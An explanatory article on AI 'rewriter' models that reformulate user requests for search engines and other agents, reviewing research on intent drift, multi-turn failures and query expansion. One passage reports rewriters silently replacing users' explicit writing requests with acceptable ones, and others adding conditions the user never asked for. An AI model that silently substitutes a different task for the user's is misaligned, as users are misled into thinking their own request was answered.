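# Keeping a user's meaning when an AI rewrites the request for another model

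## What a rewriting intermediary does and how meaning can change

Many AI systems place a language model, the rewriter, between the user and the system that does the work. The rewriter turns the user's message into a new text, which may be a search query, an image prompt, a research brief or an instruction to another AI agent. A second system, the executor, acts on that text and returns a result. The original request is what the user wrote, together with the conversation it belongs to, and the rewrite is the text the executor receives. Rewriting helps many requests succeed that would otherwise fail, but it can also change the user's meaning without anyone noticing.

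OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes how ChatGPT rewrites a user's request for a search provider. When someone types "What are some good restaurants near me?", ChatGPT estimates their location from their internet address and may then send the query "top restaurants San Francisco". If the user once mentioned being vegan and the memory feature is on, the query may become "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". The city replaces the user's own phrase "near me", but ChatGPT adds "vegan" on a guess that the user's diet applies to this meal. The guess is probably good, though someone choosing a restaurant for their visiting parents might not want that restriction.

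ChatGPT's deep research mode uses the same arrangement, as do image generators that expand a short prompt before drawing and teams of AI agents in which one model (the orchestrator) assigns tasks to others. The rewriter and executor can be two copies of the same model working from separate texts.

### Why systems rewrite at all

People write short and vague messages to chatbots. In *Conversational User-AI Intervention*, Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) took logged conversations in which the user had shown dissatisfaction and had a language model rewrite the message just before the complaint. One such message was "Ruleta Casino". With GPT-4o as both rewriter and chatbot, an automatic judge preferred the answer to the rewritten message in about 80 percent of cases. Better wording explains only part of that margin, because the strength of the answering model also matters a good deal.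 When the small model llama-3-8B did the rewriting, the rewrites' share of wins rose from 36 to 59 percent once GPT-4o took over the answering.

The researchers rated 100 of the rewrites by hand and found that 74 percent strongly kept the user's intent, 21 percent kept it somewhat, and 5 percent did worse. They could not ask the original users, so the figures measure whether a rewrite looks faithful to a careful reader of the conversation, which is a slightly easier test than being faithful.

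Messages also depend on earlier turns. *Semantic Anchoring in Agentic Memory* (2025) gives the example "Book the same place as last time, but 2 nights", where the last stay was at the Parkview Hotel. No booking system could act on that sentence without the history. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) lists typical signs of this dependence: pronouns with unclear referents, corrections such as "X is not right", and fragments like "Really?" that make sense only as replies. A rewriter for conversational search therefore has to restore the missing context first. The instructions in *Learning Multi-Step Query Rewriting via Corpus Feedback for Conversational Search* (2026) tell the model to replace pronouns with the names they refer to and to fill in omitted words from context.

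Those instructions also tell the rewriter to adopt the terminology of the passages it has already retrieved, because search engines work better with some phrasings than with others. In another of OpenAI's examples, a biotech researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, and the query becomes "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". The rewrite replaces "latest" with a year and adds "immunotherapy".

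An AI agent acting as executor needs something closer to a full briefing. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a project in which sub-agents write computer-checkable mathematics without access to the orchestrator's conversation, acting only on the instructions, notes and files they receive. *SemaClaw* (2026), which presents a framework for personal AI agents, points out that a correct hand-off therefore depends on how well the orchestrator writes, because it describes the task in ordinary language rather than in a fixed form with required fields.

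Many requests need no rewriting. *WeFair* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that leaves about 58 percent of short-video search queries on the Chinese app WeChat as users typed them.

### Words, requirements and purpose

Suppose a user asks for "a quiet hotel near the Lisbon conference centre, 12 to 15 May, under 150 euros a night, free cancellation". The request has a literal wording and a set of requirements that one can check separately, such as the location, the dates and the price limit. It also has a purpose, which the user doesn't state. Presumably they are attending a conference, want to sleep, and are not yet sure of their plans.

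Intent is what the user wants done, including the conditions and purpose that the request leaves unstated. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) similarly treats intent as the communicative goal behind a request, and notes that the same goal can be worded in many ways. A rewrite can therefore change every word and still preserve the intent. For example, the hotel request could become "Lisbon, conference-centre area, 3 nights from 12 May, max €149.99, refundable, low noise" without losing any meaning.

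A rewrite can also keep every word and lose the intent. Some designers try to prevent distortion by forbidding changes altogether. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) describes a system in which agents improve computer programs step by step, and the orchestrator must pass on the user's task description unchanged. This rule is sensible when the description is complete in itself. But if a user asked for "the same place as last time", the executor would receive those exact words and not know which place the user meant.

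Copying a request word for word can also fail to convey its purpose. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests models on 205 simulated phone tasks with conditions that users expect but do not mention. For example, someone at a medical appointment who says "Turn on Do Not Disturb" may want an exception for emergency contacts, and "Delete old documents to free up space" does not cover active projects or files without a backup. The best of 16 models met every condition in 48.3 percent of the scenarios. The researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed, so this rate is a poor guide to performance on everyday requests, but the results show that a model can follow a request's words without serving its purpose.

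*AURA* (2026) gives a rough measure of how much literal answers miss, using 100 questions written to hide the real need behind a literal one. For instance, a user who asks "where is X?" may really want to know whether X is available. On average, literal answers scored 0.223 out of 1 for covering the hidden need, an agent that did not explicitly infer the user's intent scored 0.733, and an agent that did scored 0.804. Most of the improvement therefore came from going beyond the literal answer, and explicit inference added a little more.

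OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, says models should consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its literal wording. It mentions a user who forgets to type "not", whose request would mean the opposite of what they intended if it were copied exactly. It also says that a model helping someone through a difficult situation with a colleague may suggest ways to approach the colleague, but must never message the colleague on its own initiative. Similarly, a rewriter may infer the user's purpose to interpret a request, but not to replace the request with a better plan.

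Faithfulness is the degree to which a rewrite keeps the user's requirements and adds none that the user would reject. The definition allows other additions because useful rewrites often make them. For example, a rewriter that supplies the year for "12 to 15 May" adds a requirement to which no user would object.

### Five ways to change a request

Suppose the rewriter sends a hotel search the query "top-rated four-star hotels in central Lisbon, 12 to 15 May, about 150 euros a night". Only the dates still match the user's request, even though the query reads like a competent one.

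| The user wrote | The rewrite has | Kind of change | Effect on the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| "quiet" | nothing | Omission | A hotel above a nightclub qualifies |
| "free cancellation" | nothing | Omission | A non-refundable room qualifies |
| nothing about ratings | "top-rated" | Addition | A decent hotel with middling reviews drops out |
| "a hotel" | "four-star hotels" | Narrowing | A three-star hotel next to the venue drops out |
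| "under 150 euros" | "about 150 euros" | Weakening | A room at 160 euros qualifies |
| "near the Lisbon conference centre" | "in central Lisbon" | Substitution | The search covers a different part of town |

Omission drops a requirement. Addition imposes a condition on something the user left open. Narrowing restricts something the user mentioned to part of its range, and weakening loosens a firm condition. Substitution replaces the user's requirement or task with a different one. These categories overlap, and "four-star" could also count as an addition, since any added condition narrows the results. The labels are still useful because the changes do different kinds of damage.

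Omission and weakening let in results that the user would have ruled out. The user can easily catch some of these, such as a listed price of 160 euros, but discovers others, such as noise at night, only during the stay. Addition and narrowing remove results that the user would have accepted, and these are harder to catch because the user never sees the missing hotels. Substitution can let in unwanted results and remove acceptable ones at the same time. The changes can also make each other worse. For example, four-star hotels in a city centre tend to cost more, and "about 150 euros" then lets the higher prices through.

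Part of this list also appears in research on models that answer users directly. *Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) splits a question into short statements that each express one requirement, then checks an answer against them one at a time. It groups failures into omission and misinterpretation, and defines misinterpretation as responding to something the user never supplied. In one example, the user asks for three explorers from Spain who sailed around the world, and the model offers Ferdinand Magellan while noting that he was born in Portugal. The model missed one requirement, but what it wrote about Magellan was accurate. Fact-checking alone would not catch this error, so the answer has to be compared with the request.

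In the rewrites that Sarkar and colleagues examined, meaning seems to have changed mainly when the rewriter added or substituted content. For software questions, the rewrites that kept the intent poorly were often those meant to make the message more specific or its goal clearer. Rewrites that only tidied the structure or trimmed the wording mostly kept the intent. For writing requests, most of the losses occurred when the user had asked for explicit or otherwise inappropriate text and the rewriter turned the request into an acceptable one, often changing the intent completely. There may be good reasons to decline such a request, but if the rewriter replaces it with a different one, the user may mistake the result for an answer to their own.

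### Why the user often cannot notice

*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) reports a small failure in which the orchestrator, GPT-5, changed the subject of a user's question. Part of the original request was for the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5 instead sent its executor a request for the release year of the song "The Night We Met" by Lord Huron. The executor returned 2015, the correct year for the song, when the user needed the year for the novel.

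Nobody in this chain was well placed to see the error. The executor started with a fresh context and had only the question about the song, so judged by that question it had succeeded. The orchestrator received the executor's final answer without the searches behind it. In an ordinary product, the user would see a year next to a title. OpenAI notes that users typically see only the messages a product designates for them, which sometimes include messages to and from tools.

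The same thing would happen with the hotel search. Every hotel it returned could be top-rated, four-star, central and about 150 euros, exactly as the rewritten request specified. From that list, the user might conclude that Lisbon has no cheap, quiet hotels in May.

A silent reinterpretation changes the meaning of a request without telling the user. Stating the guess ("I looked only at four-star hotels") makes it a disclosed assumption, which the user can correct. Some evidence suggests that people want this. *LEGOUI* (2026), a study of a tool that turns prompts into interface designs, found that participants needed to see how the system had translated their prompt into design decisions and where it had filled in missing details. They could then judge whether the guesses fitted the design they had in mind.

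### Two meanings of "intent drift"

Researchers use "intent drift" for two different problems, so readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about the other.

Ren and colleagues attribute intent drift to the rewriter. For example, a WeChat user searches for "crepe cake" wanting videos of people eating it, but the rewriter steers the search toward recipes. They define drift fairly narrowly, as a change that the user's context supports but that differs from what the user wants right now. They count additions with no support in the context separately, as hallucinations. In their tests, drift was more common than hallucination for every system they compared. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, drifted on 4.16 percent of the queries that needed rewriting and hallucinated on 0.78 percent. A rewrite can therefore draw on evidence from the user's history and still be unfaithful. When judging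 faithfulness, it makes sense to count both kinds of error as intent drift, defined as any difference the rewriter introduces between the user's intent and the intent the rewrite expresses.

In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) use "drift" differently, for cases where the old version of a requirement still shapes the final answer after the user has revised or withdrawn it during the conversation. They represent intent as a set of goals that the user can add, delete or replace. On a fixed set of 125 tasks, the average score was 0.778 when the user stated the final task in a single message and 0.469 when the task emerged through revisions. Conversations with the same number of turns but no revisions scored 0.734, so length alone accounts for little of the loss.

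*Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses "user intent drift" to mean a user's change of mind, which is not a failure. Under its definition, drift occurs when a requirement the user had before a turn is missing after it. Changing the dates of a hotel booking would count as drift, but adding a request for breakfast would not.

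A single rewrite can have both problems. Suppose the user changes a hotel stay from 12–15 May to 13–16 May, and the rewriter sends "four-star hotels, 12 to 15 May". The dates are outdated, and the user never asked for four stars. Zhang and colleagues' StateForge maintains an up-to-date list of active requirements, which would correct the dates. The list would catch the four-star condition only if someone also checked the rewrite for conditions that are not on it.

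## Reconstructing a request from the conversation

People often describe a task over several messages, and language models do worse on these tasks than when they get all the details at once. A rewriter can help by gathering the details into a single request.

### Why tasks that arrive in pieces go wrong

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions from existing tests into fragments that together contain the same information. One instruction is a math problem about Jay, who builds 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes and wants 60. In the split version, a user simulated by GPT-4o-mini first asks "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and then supplies at most one of the other details per turn.

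Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were on average 39 percent lower when the instructions arrived in fragments over several turns than when they were given in full. When the researchers gave the models all the fragments at once, as a bullet list, scores were 95.1 percent of those for the original instructions. Most of the loss therefore came from spreading the text over several turns rather than from splitting it. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two turns were enough to cause the problem.

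The models' consistency fell more than their ability. Laban and colleagues ran every task ten times. Scores in the best runs fell by 16 percent, while the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled. One important reason is that models answer too early. They fill in missing details with assumptions and keep using them after the user has supplied the real details.

Repeating the details helps, but the earlier answers still lower the model's score. When the simulated user restated every fragment in one last message, GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6. It averaged 90.9 when given the same fragments in a fresh conversation. A rewriter that sends the executor a new text without the old conversation could avoid the loss caused by the earlier answers.

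A similar problem occurs in real conversations. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* reports an automatic check of 150 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. In about 14 percent of turns, GPT-5.2 wrongly carried something over from an earlier reply. Most often, it kept following that reply after the user had corrected or changed the request. In an example from the same study, a user asked for code using t-SNE instead of UMAP (both methods for plotting complex data), and the model kept a setting from the UMAP code, which caused a bug.

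The rewriter still has to read the earlier replies, even if the executor works better without most of them. When a WildChat user wrote "The second one is not working", only the model's previous list of references showed what "one" meant.

Newer models cope better with some of this. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested GPT 5.5 on simple math problems. The model scored 99.0 with the full task in one message, 96.0 when the user held back two details, and 97.0 when the user changed two details. Switching twice from one task to another lowered the score to 87.5, and all three kinds of change together lowered it to 80.5. On 100 web-research questions, holding back details was enough to cut the score from 65 to 46. But the score was higher, at 57, when the user made the other changes as well, so these figures are rough.

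Small models still do much worse when a request arrives over several turns, even if the user never changes their mind. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), the score of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on coding tasks fell from 78 to 28 under these conditions.

### The Mediator-Assistant design

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, built a rewriter for conversations like these. They call the rewriter the mediator and the executor the assistant. The system works in four steps:

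1. **Collect pairs.** Each pair consists of a conversation in which the model failed and a wording of the same task with which it succeeded. In a real product, the pairs could come from users who keep rephrasing a request until it works. For the experiment, the researchers paired failed conversations from Laban and colleagues' benchmark with the complete instructions. They used five examples from each kind of task and removed those examples from the test.
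2. **Extract rules.** Another model, the refiner, compares the pairs and writes a short list of rules for turning conversations into good requests.
3. **Rewrite the request.** The mediator reads the rules and the conversation so far. It then writes a complete request in the first person, as if the user had written it.
4. **Carry it out.** The assistant acts on the rewrite and does not see the conversation behind it.

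Under one set of extracted rules, the mediator should take facts only from the user's messages, remove conversational filler such as "by the way", put the starting conditions first and end with the user's question unchanged. For the snowball problem, a rewrite that follows these rules might be "Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. When will he have 60?"

The reasoning behind the design is that a model has to do two things: work out what the user wants, and then do it. Liu and colleagues express this as a formula. With G for a possible intent, C for the conversation and R for a particular response, it reads:

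P(R | C) = Σ P(R | G) × P(G | C), summed over all possible intents G

P(G | C) represents intent inference, the probability that the model infers intent G from conversation C. P(R | G) represents task execution, the probability that it produces response R given that intent.

Suppose a model infers the right intent half the time, completes 90 percent of those tasks correctly, and always fails when it infers the wrong intent. It will get 45 percent of tasks right. A rewriter that raises correct inference to 80 percent would raise the success rate to 72 percent, even though the model is no better at the task itself.

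The conversation can still affect the model's answer after the model knows the intent, contrary to the formula's assumption. In Laban and colleagues' test, GPT-4o did much worse with a full restatement at the end of a long conversation than with the same details in a fresh one. Tack and colleagues saw a smaller effect when they restated the user's true intent at every turn. On database questions with task switches, GPT 5.5 improved from 65 to 75 but did not reach its single-message score of 80. The mediator may therefore help both by clarifying the intent and by keeping the old conversation away from the assistant.

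The mediator improved GPT-5.2's scores on all four kinds of task, but by very different amounts:

| Task | Full instruction | Fragments | Fragments with mediator | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 83.2 | 39.4 | 69.1 | 68% |
| Writing database queries | 96.3 | 49.4 | 64.5 | 32% |
| Calling software tools | 90.2 | 35.6 | 76.2 | 74% |
| Solving math problems | 94.5 | 69.6 | 80.6 | 44% |

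GPT-5.2's average rose from 48.5 with fragments to 72.6 with the mediator. The four full-instruction scores average about 91, although Liu and colleagues report 92.7. The other two models improved by similar amounts, GPT-4o-mini from 53.6 to 73.9 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking from 60.8 to 81.9. Results also varied less between repeated runs.

Liu and colleagues then compared the mediator with two simpler aids for GPT-4o-mini. A summary of the conversation raised the average only from 53.6 to 54.7, and Mem0, a memory tool that stores and retrieves facts about the user, raised it to 56.5. Liu and colleagues conclude that a system has to work out how the user wants to apply these facts, as well as recall them.

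An even simpler method is to paste the user's messages into one list. Laban and colleagues did this with bullet lists, and GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4 on the same four kinds of task, about ten points more than with the mediator. The two experiments differ in some ways, such as the order of the fragments, but GPT-4o-mini's scores with full instructions were almost identical (86.8 and 86.9). So the mediator probably lost or distorted some details that plain copying would have kept.

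Copying works this well partly because the benchmark's users never change their minds. If someone changed the dates of a hotel booking, a pasted list would contain both the old and new dates, while a good rewriter would send only the new ones.

*ERGO* (2025) describes a system that falls between the two approaches. The system monitors how uncertain the model is about its next words. When that uncertainty rises sharply, it merges the user's messages into one prompt and starts again. The merged prompt leaves out the assistant's replies, and *ERGO* acknowledges that this may remove context the task needs.

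### The information limit on rewriting

Liu and colleagues attribute the failures partly to missing information. In their view, users leave out so much that the conversation does not show what they want, so the model responds to what an average user would mean. They argue that larger models and better training cannot solve this problem.

If the information really were missing, a rewriter reading the same conversation could not recover it either. An executor that sees only the rewrite cannot learn more about the user's intent than the rewriter's inputs contain. In symbols:

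I(G; W) ≤ I(G; C, H)

Here G is the user's intent, W is the rewrite, C is the conversation, and H is anything else the rewriter reads, such as rules or stored preferences. I(X; Y) is the mutual information between X and Y, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The inequality holds because the user's intent can affect the rewrite only through what the rewriter has read.

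This is a case of the data processing inequality. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains that processing data, whether by fixed rules or randomly, cannot increase the information it carries about something else. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) applies the inequality to messages that one model writes for another.

For example, suppose a user asks for "the same hotel as last year", and neither the conversation nor the system's memory contains its name. The rewriter could name a popular hotel and might be right, but the name would be a guess based on what travelers usually choose. To do better, it would need another source, such as an old booking confirmation or an answer from the user.

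Liu and colleagues address this problem by giving the mediator the user's history, in the form of the extracted rules. A history can contain useful information about what someone means, but their experiment does not really test this because, as the researchers acknowledge, the benchmark's simulated users all behave in much the same way. The sample rules are instructions for tidying up a conversation and contain nothing about an individual's habits.

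By the last turn, the fragments contain the whole task, so the benchmark measures how well a system reassembles details the user has already given. Liu and colleagues concede that the model usually has the facts but fails to apply them. Their results therefore support using a rewriter for requests scattered across turns, but not for requests that leave something out.

Training results also count against the claim that the information is missing. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each model first learned to wait or ask while details were missing, then learned to answer a fragmented math problem as it would answer the same fragments in a single list. The trained models reached 92 to 100 percent of their original single-message scores on math without a rewriter. They could not have done this if the conversations had lacked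 the necessary facts.

In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) also reduced the problem through training, by teaching a model to keep a short running memory of the conversation. The trained model did better than models that worked from the full history, even when it was also given the full history during testing.

A model can fail to use information it already has, so the mediator can produce large gains despite the information limit. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) illustrates this with encrypted military messages. The messages contain the enemy's plans, but a reader who cannot break the code learns nothing from them. Decrypting the messages makes the plans usable without adding new facts. Similarly, a rewriter can make the information in a long conversation easier to use for an executor that handles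 long conversations badly.

In theory, a single model that reads everything should do at least as well as two models that pass a message between them. *PACE* (2026) points out that this holds only if the single model reasons as well over long contexts as over short ones. Models that lose track of a conversation do not meet that condition.

The benefit also depends on the system that receives the rewritten request. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tests systems that look up documents before answering. When earlier messages were restated, systems that first pick out names and other key terms from the query came close to their single-message scores. Systems that search with the raw text received the same details but recovered only part of the loss.

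A rewrite can also leave out much of what the rewriter knew. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025) studies small models that condense long texts for larger models to use. The larger model tended to do better when the condensed text kept more information about the original. A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5 was 1.6 times as accurate in this role as a 1.5-billion-parameter version, and its texts were much shorter. A good rewrite can therefore be brief, but if it omits a detail, an executor that sees only the rewrite won't have that detail.

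### Rewriting messages from dissatisfied users

Real users leave out information that a benchmark's fragments would eventually supply. The WildChat study by Sarkar and colleagues is more realistic in this respect. In it, a model rewrote the message that led to a user's complaint. The study covered five common types of request, including software questions, writing tasks and math questions.

The rewriter first decided whether the message needed changing. If it did, the rewriter proposed a new version and listed any assumptions it made. A chatbot answered the new version, and GPT-4o used a five-point scale to compare the rewritten exchange with the original one in the log. The table gives the percentage of cases in which GPT-4o preferred the rewritten exchange.

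| Rewriter | Same model also answers (range across request types) | GPT-4o answers (overall) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73–87% | 80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69–80% | not reported |
| Llama-3-70B | 51–74% | not reported |
| Llama-3-8B | 32–56% | 59% |
| Ministral-3B | 41–47% | 67% |

Ministral-3B was a better rewriter than the larger Llama-3-8B, at least when GPT-4o wrote the answers. Rewriting also worked better later in a conversation for every model except Ministral-3B. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, won 68 percent of comparisons in conversations with fewer than five turns and 81 percent in longer ones. This pattern is consistent with the rewriter recovering intent from context, since a longer conversation usually contains more evidence about what the user wants.

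However, the win rates probably overstate the benefit of rewriting. Each new answer was compared with a logged answer that had already displeased the user, and sometimes the new answer also came from a stronger model. A second answer to the original message might also have won many of these comparisons. The study did not test this, so its results don't show how much of the improvement came from better wording and how much from simply generating a new answer.

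Some of the losses occurred because rewriters did the wrong task. When a message began with "modify:", for example, the rewriter sometimes modified the user's text instead of rewriting the request.

Rewriting often involves guesswork. Human raters found possible assumptions in 74 of 100 conversations and considered them very plausible in 65 percent of those cases. In one rewrite that led to a worse answer, the AI assumed that the user had Excel 2016. In another, which led to a better answer, it assumed that the user wanted a story continued in the same style. But answers were not clearly better when the assumptions were more plausible. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that a system should ask the user a question early in a conversation, when it has little evidence for a guess.

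Five of the researchers also checked GPT-4o's judgments on these 100 conversations, with at least two rating each one. GPT-4o gave the most extreme scores in 82 percent of cases, compared with 12 percent for the humans. The humans rated 23 percent of the pairs as equally good. With those ties removed, agreement between GPT-4o and the humans on which exchange was better was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. GPT-4o's scores were therefore a reasonable guide to which exchange looked better, but not to how much better.

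A better-looking answer doesn't show that the rewrite preserved the user's intent, because GPT-4o saw each answer after the version of the user's message it responded to. An answer to a rewritten request therefore appeared to be what the user had asked for. Suppose a user wants help fixing a formula in an old spreadsheet, and the rewriter asks for a guide to building a new one. GPT-4o could easily prefer a clear, complete guide that matched the rewritten message to a poor answer about the formula, even though the guide would leave the user's spreadsheet broken.

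The separate human ratings of intent are better evidence because the raters compared the two messages directly, although they knew which one was the rewrite. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal test would try rewrites with live users. No direct replication from 2026 seems to do this.

A newer dataset, *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of how much outside judges miss. Its 1,058 participants chatted with AI models and privately noted why they sent each message and what they thought of each reply. Three leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then tried to infer these notes from the conversations. On a five-point similarity scale, where 2 means minimal overlap and 3 means partial overlap, their guesses averaged 2.93 for the users' reasons and 2.54 for their reactions.

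These scores do not mean that the models misunderstood most requests. A traveler might ask for a packing list partly because they are nervous about a first trip abroad, and the nervousness may not change what belongs on the list. But it could change the answer, for example if the traveler wanted reassurance or more detailed steps, and a judge who reads only the conversation may not know whether it does.

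The private notes also revealed about 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction, compared with only 450 in the users' messages. A study that starts from visible complaints will miss many dissatisfied users. For the same reason, a user's silence after a rewrite is weak evidence that the rewriter understood the request.

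## Rewriting search queries

Search engines rewrote queries long before chatbots existed, because people and documents often use different words for the same thing. Someone may search for "heart attack" when the most useful article says "myocardial infarction". A language model can supply the missing words, but it can also add words that lead to results about something else.

### From a question to a set of queries

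Suppose someone has been asking a chatbot about heat pumps and then writes, "Are they worth it in an old house?" The rewriter may take up to four steps before sending a query to the search engine, which is the executor here.

The memory system in *Scalaris* (2026) first resolves references to earlier turns to produce a complete question, such as "Are heat pumps worth it in an old house?" It uses this question for every search that follows, so a mistake at this step affects all the results.

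A rewriter can change the user's meaning even under strict instructions. The prompt in *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) includes a rule against introducing new concepts. In its worked example, a user asks "who takes photos of planes in the air" and then adds "No, I meant photos in the air." The rewrite given is "Who takes photos of airplanes while they are in the air?" The user's correction suggests that the photographer should be in the air, but most readers would think the rewrite is about planes in flight, which seems to be the reading the user had just rejected.

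Next, the rewriter may add terms such as "insulation", "retrofit" and "running costs". Cloudflare's *Query rewriting*, a help page for its AI search product, lists synonyms and specialist terminology among the useful additions. It also lists removing "irrelevant details", but the rewriter has to decide what is irrelevant, and in a hotel search it might drop the word "quiet".

The rewriter can also write a hypothetical answer, such as "Heat pumps can work well in older homes, but poor insulation raises running costs." Query2doc adds this passage to the query, and HyDE looks for documents that resemble it. The passage doesn't have to be true, as long as it resembles pages that contain the real answer.

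HyDE relies on dense retrieval, in which a model converts texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and the search engine looks for close matches. Keyword search instead scores documents by the words they share with the query, usually with a method called BM25.

Finally, the rewriter may split the question into "heat pump installation cost", "heat pump running costs in poorly insulated houses" and "gas boiler running costs". Some questions need to be split. Elastic, a search software company, gives the example of a question about an average tuition fee, where the system has to retrieve university profiles before it can calculate the average.

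*Faithful Query Resolution for Conversational Search* (2026) separates interpreting the request from broadening the search, which these steps can mix up. Its rewriter makes only the edits needed to make the question understandable, because extra context can bring in a different task or a personal constraint that the user never mentioned. Other queries then broaden the search. This makes errors easier to trace, since a strange term in the first query can only be a misinterpretation.

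### Query drift

Early systems expanded the user's query with terms from documents. In pseudo-relevance feedback, the system runs the query, assumes that the top few results are relevant, adds typical words from them to the query and searches again. This can cause what researchers call query drift. In an example from the textbook page *Pseudo relevance feedback* (2008), if someone searches for copper mines and the top results are all about mines in Chile, the second search may move toward documents about Chile.

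Tu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Pseudo-Relevance Feedback*, give a common formula for the new query. Slightly simplified, it is:

new weight of a word = (1 − α) × its weight in the original query + α × its share of the words in the top results

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the new query's weight comes from the top results. "Chile" has no weight in the original query, but if it makes up 4 percent of the words in the top results and α is 0.5, it gets 2 percent of the weight in the new query. That is small, but "Santiago", "Atacama" and the names of Chilean mining companies may each get a little weight too, and together these words can change the topic.

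People kept using query expansion because it works on average. *Query-drift prevention for robust query expansion* (2008) reports that it improved retrieval overall but did worse than the original query for many individual searches. *LoL* (2022) lists the usual defences against this, such as expanding only some queries, filtering the documents that supply the new terms, and giving the original query more weight.

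Language models can generate terms from what they learned in training, so the system no longer has to assume that the top results are relevant. But as Tu and colleagues point out, it has to assume instead that the generated text reflects what the user wants.

### Unfamiliar and ambiguous queries

*LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries* (Abe, Takeoka and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption in two situations where it seemed likely to fail. The study used GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, which are now old models, and three kinds of expansion: adding keywords, adding a hypothetical answer, and rewording the question.

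The researchers tested whether a model was familiar with a query by having it answer the question and comparing its answer with the correct one. They then measured how much expansion helped the queries the model could answer and those it could not. The table shows the change in nDCG@10 for Llama-3-8B on MS MARCO, a collection of real web searches. nDCG@10 measures ranking quality, here on a scale from 0 to 100, and is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the first ten results.

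| Expansion | Keyword search, unfamiliar | Keyword search, familiar | Dense retrieval, unfamiliar | Dense retrieval, familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | −1.6 | +1.6 | −8.6 | −4.4 |
| Hypothetical answer | −1.1 | +4.0 | −14.1 | −8.2 |
| Reworded question | 0.0 | +1.8 | −7.1 | −3.4 |

Familiarity made a difference in every row, although dense retrieval got worse even when the model knew the answer. The comparison is imperfect because, with keyword search, the unfamiliar queries scored 27.2 before expansion and the familiar ones 20.1, which left the unfamiliar ones less room to improve. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the two groups started about level. There, a hypothetical answer improved keyword search by 9.4 points for familiar queries and 7.4 for unfamiliar ones, so expansion helped less when the model didn't know the answer, but it still helped.

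The damage seems to come mostly from invented or unrelated terms, especially names. A hypothetical answer to a "who" or "what" question often contains a proper noun, and search engines give proper nouns a lot of weight. If the model guesses the wrong person, the search engine will look for that person. Answers to "how" questions contain fewer names, and on MS MARCO, expansion still helped with these questions when the model lacked the knowledge to answer them. Rewording was the safest method because the model doesn't need to know the answer to rephrase a question.

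To study ambiguity, Abe and colleagues used three datasets that list the possible interpretations of each query. In AmbigDocs, which covers names shared by several people or things, they compared queries with two or three interpretations against queries with four or more. They measured recall, the share of relevant documents that appear in the first 100 results. With dense retrieval, adding a hypothetical answer cut recall by 17.0 points for the less ambiguous queries and by 25.5 points for the more ambiguous ones.

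When a model expands a query containing a shared name, it tends to write about the most famous person or thing with that name, and the added words make the others harder to find. The researchers ranked the interpretations of each name by Wikipedia page views and checked how well the search found documents for each. Expansion generally helped with the most popular interpretation, or at least did no harm, but was less useful for rarer ones.

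The effect was weaker in AmbigQA, where only 23 percent of the ambiguous questions involve a name that could refer to different things. Many of the others are unclear about something like the time period. Abe and colleagues suggest that the documents for different readings of such a question are similar, so a search for one reading also finds documents for the others.

Newer models can do better, at least when the prompt mentions the ambiguity. In *DEEPAMBIGQA* (2025), researchers told GPT-5 to expand and disambiguate a question before answering it. Recall, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.13 for ambiguous questions and by 0.02 for the others. These questions require complete lists of answers, so the model had a reason to look for every reading, which it wouldn't have if it were just asked to "improve this query".

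### When a plain rewrite helps

Many products use a simpler method: a model rewrites the query once, without seeing any search results. Kotte (2026), in *Not All Queries Need Rewriting*, tested this with a typical instruction, which asked for better retrieval while "preserving the original intent while improving clarity and adding relevant context". The rewriter was Ministral 8B, a small model, and the search engine used dense retrieval in four configurations. Ranking quality, again measured as nDCG@10, changed by these amounts on average:

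| Test set | Queries | Change |
|---|---|---|
| FiQA (personal finance questions) | 648 | −9.0% |
| TREC-COVID (research questions about the pandemic) | 50 | +5.1% |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 300 | +0.3%, not significant |

The loss on FiQA is well established. It appeared in all four configurations, and GPT-4o-mini caused a similar loss. The gain on TREC-COVID was measured on only 50 queries and is no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing three datasets.

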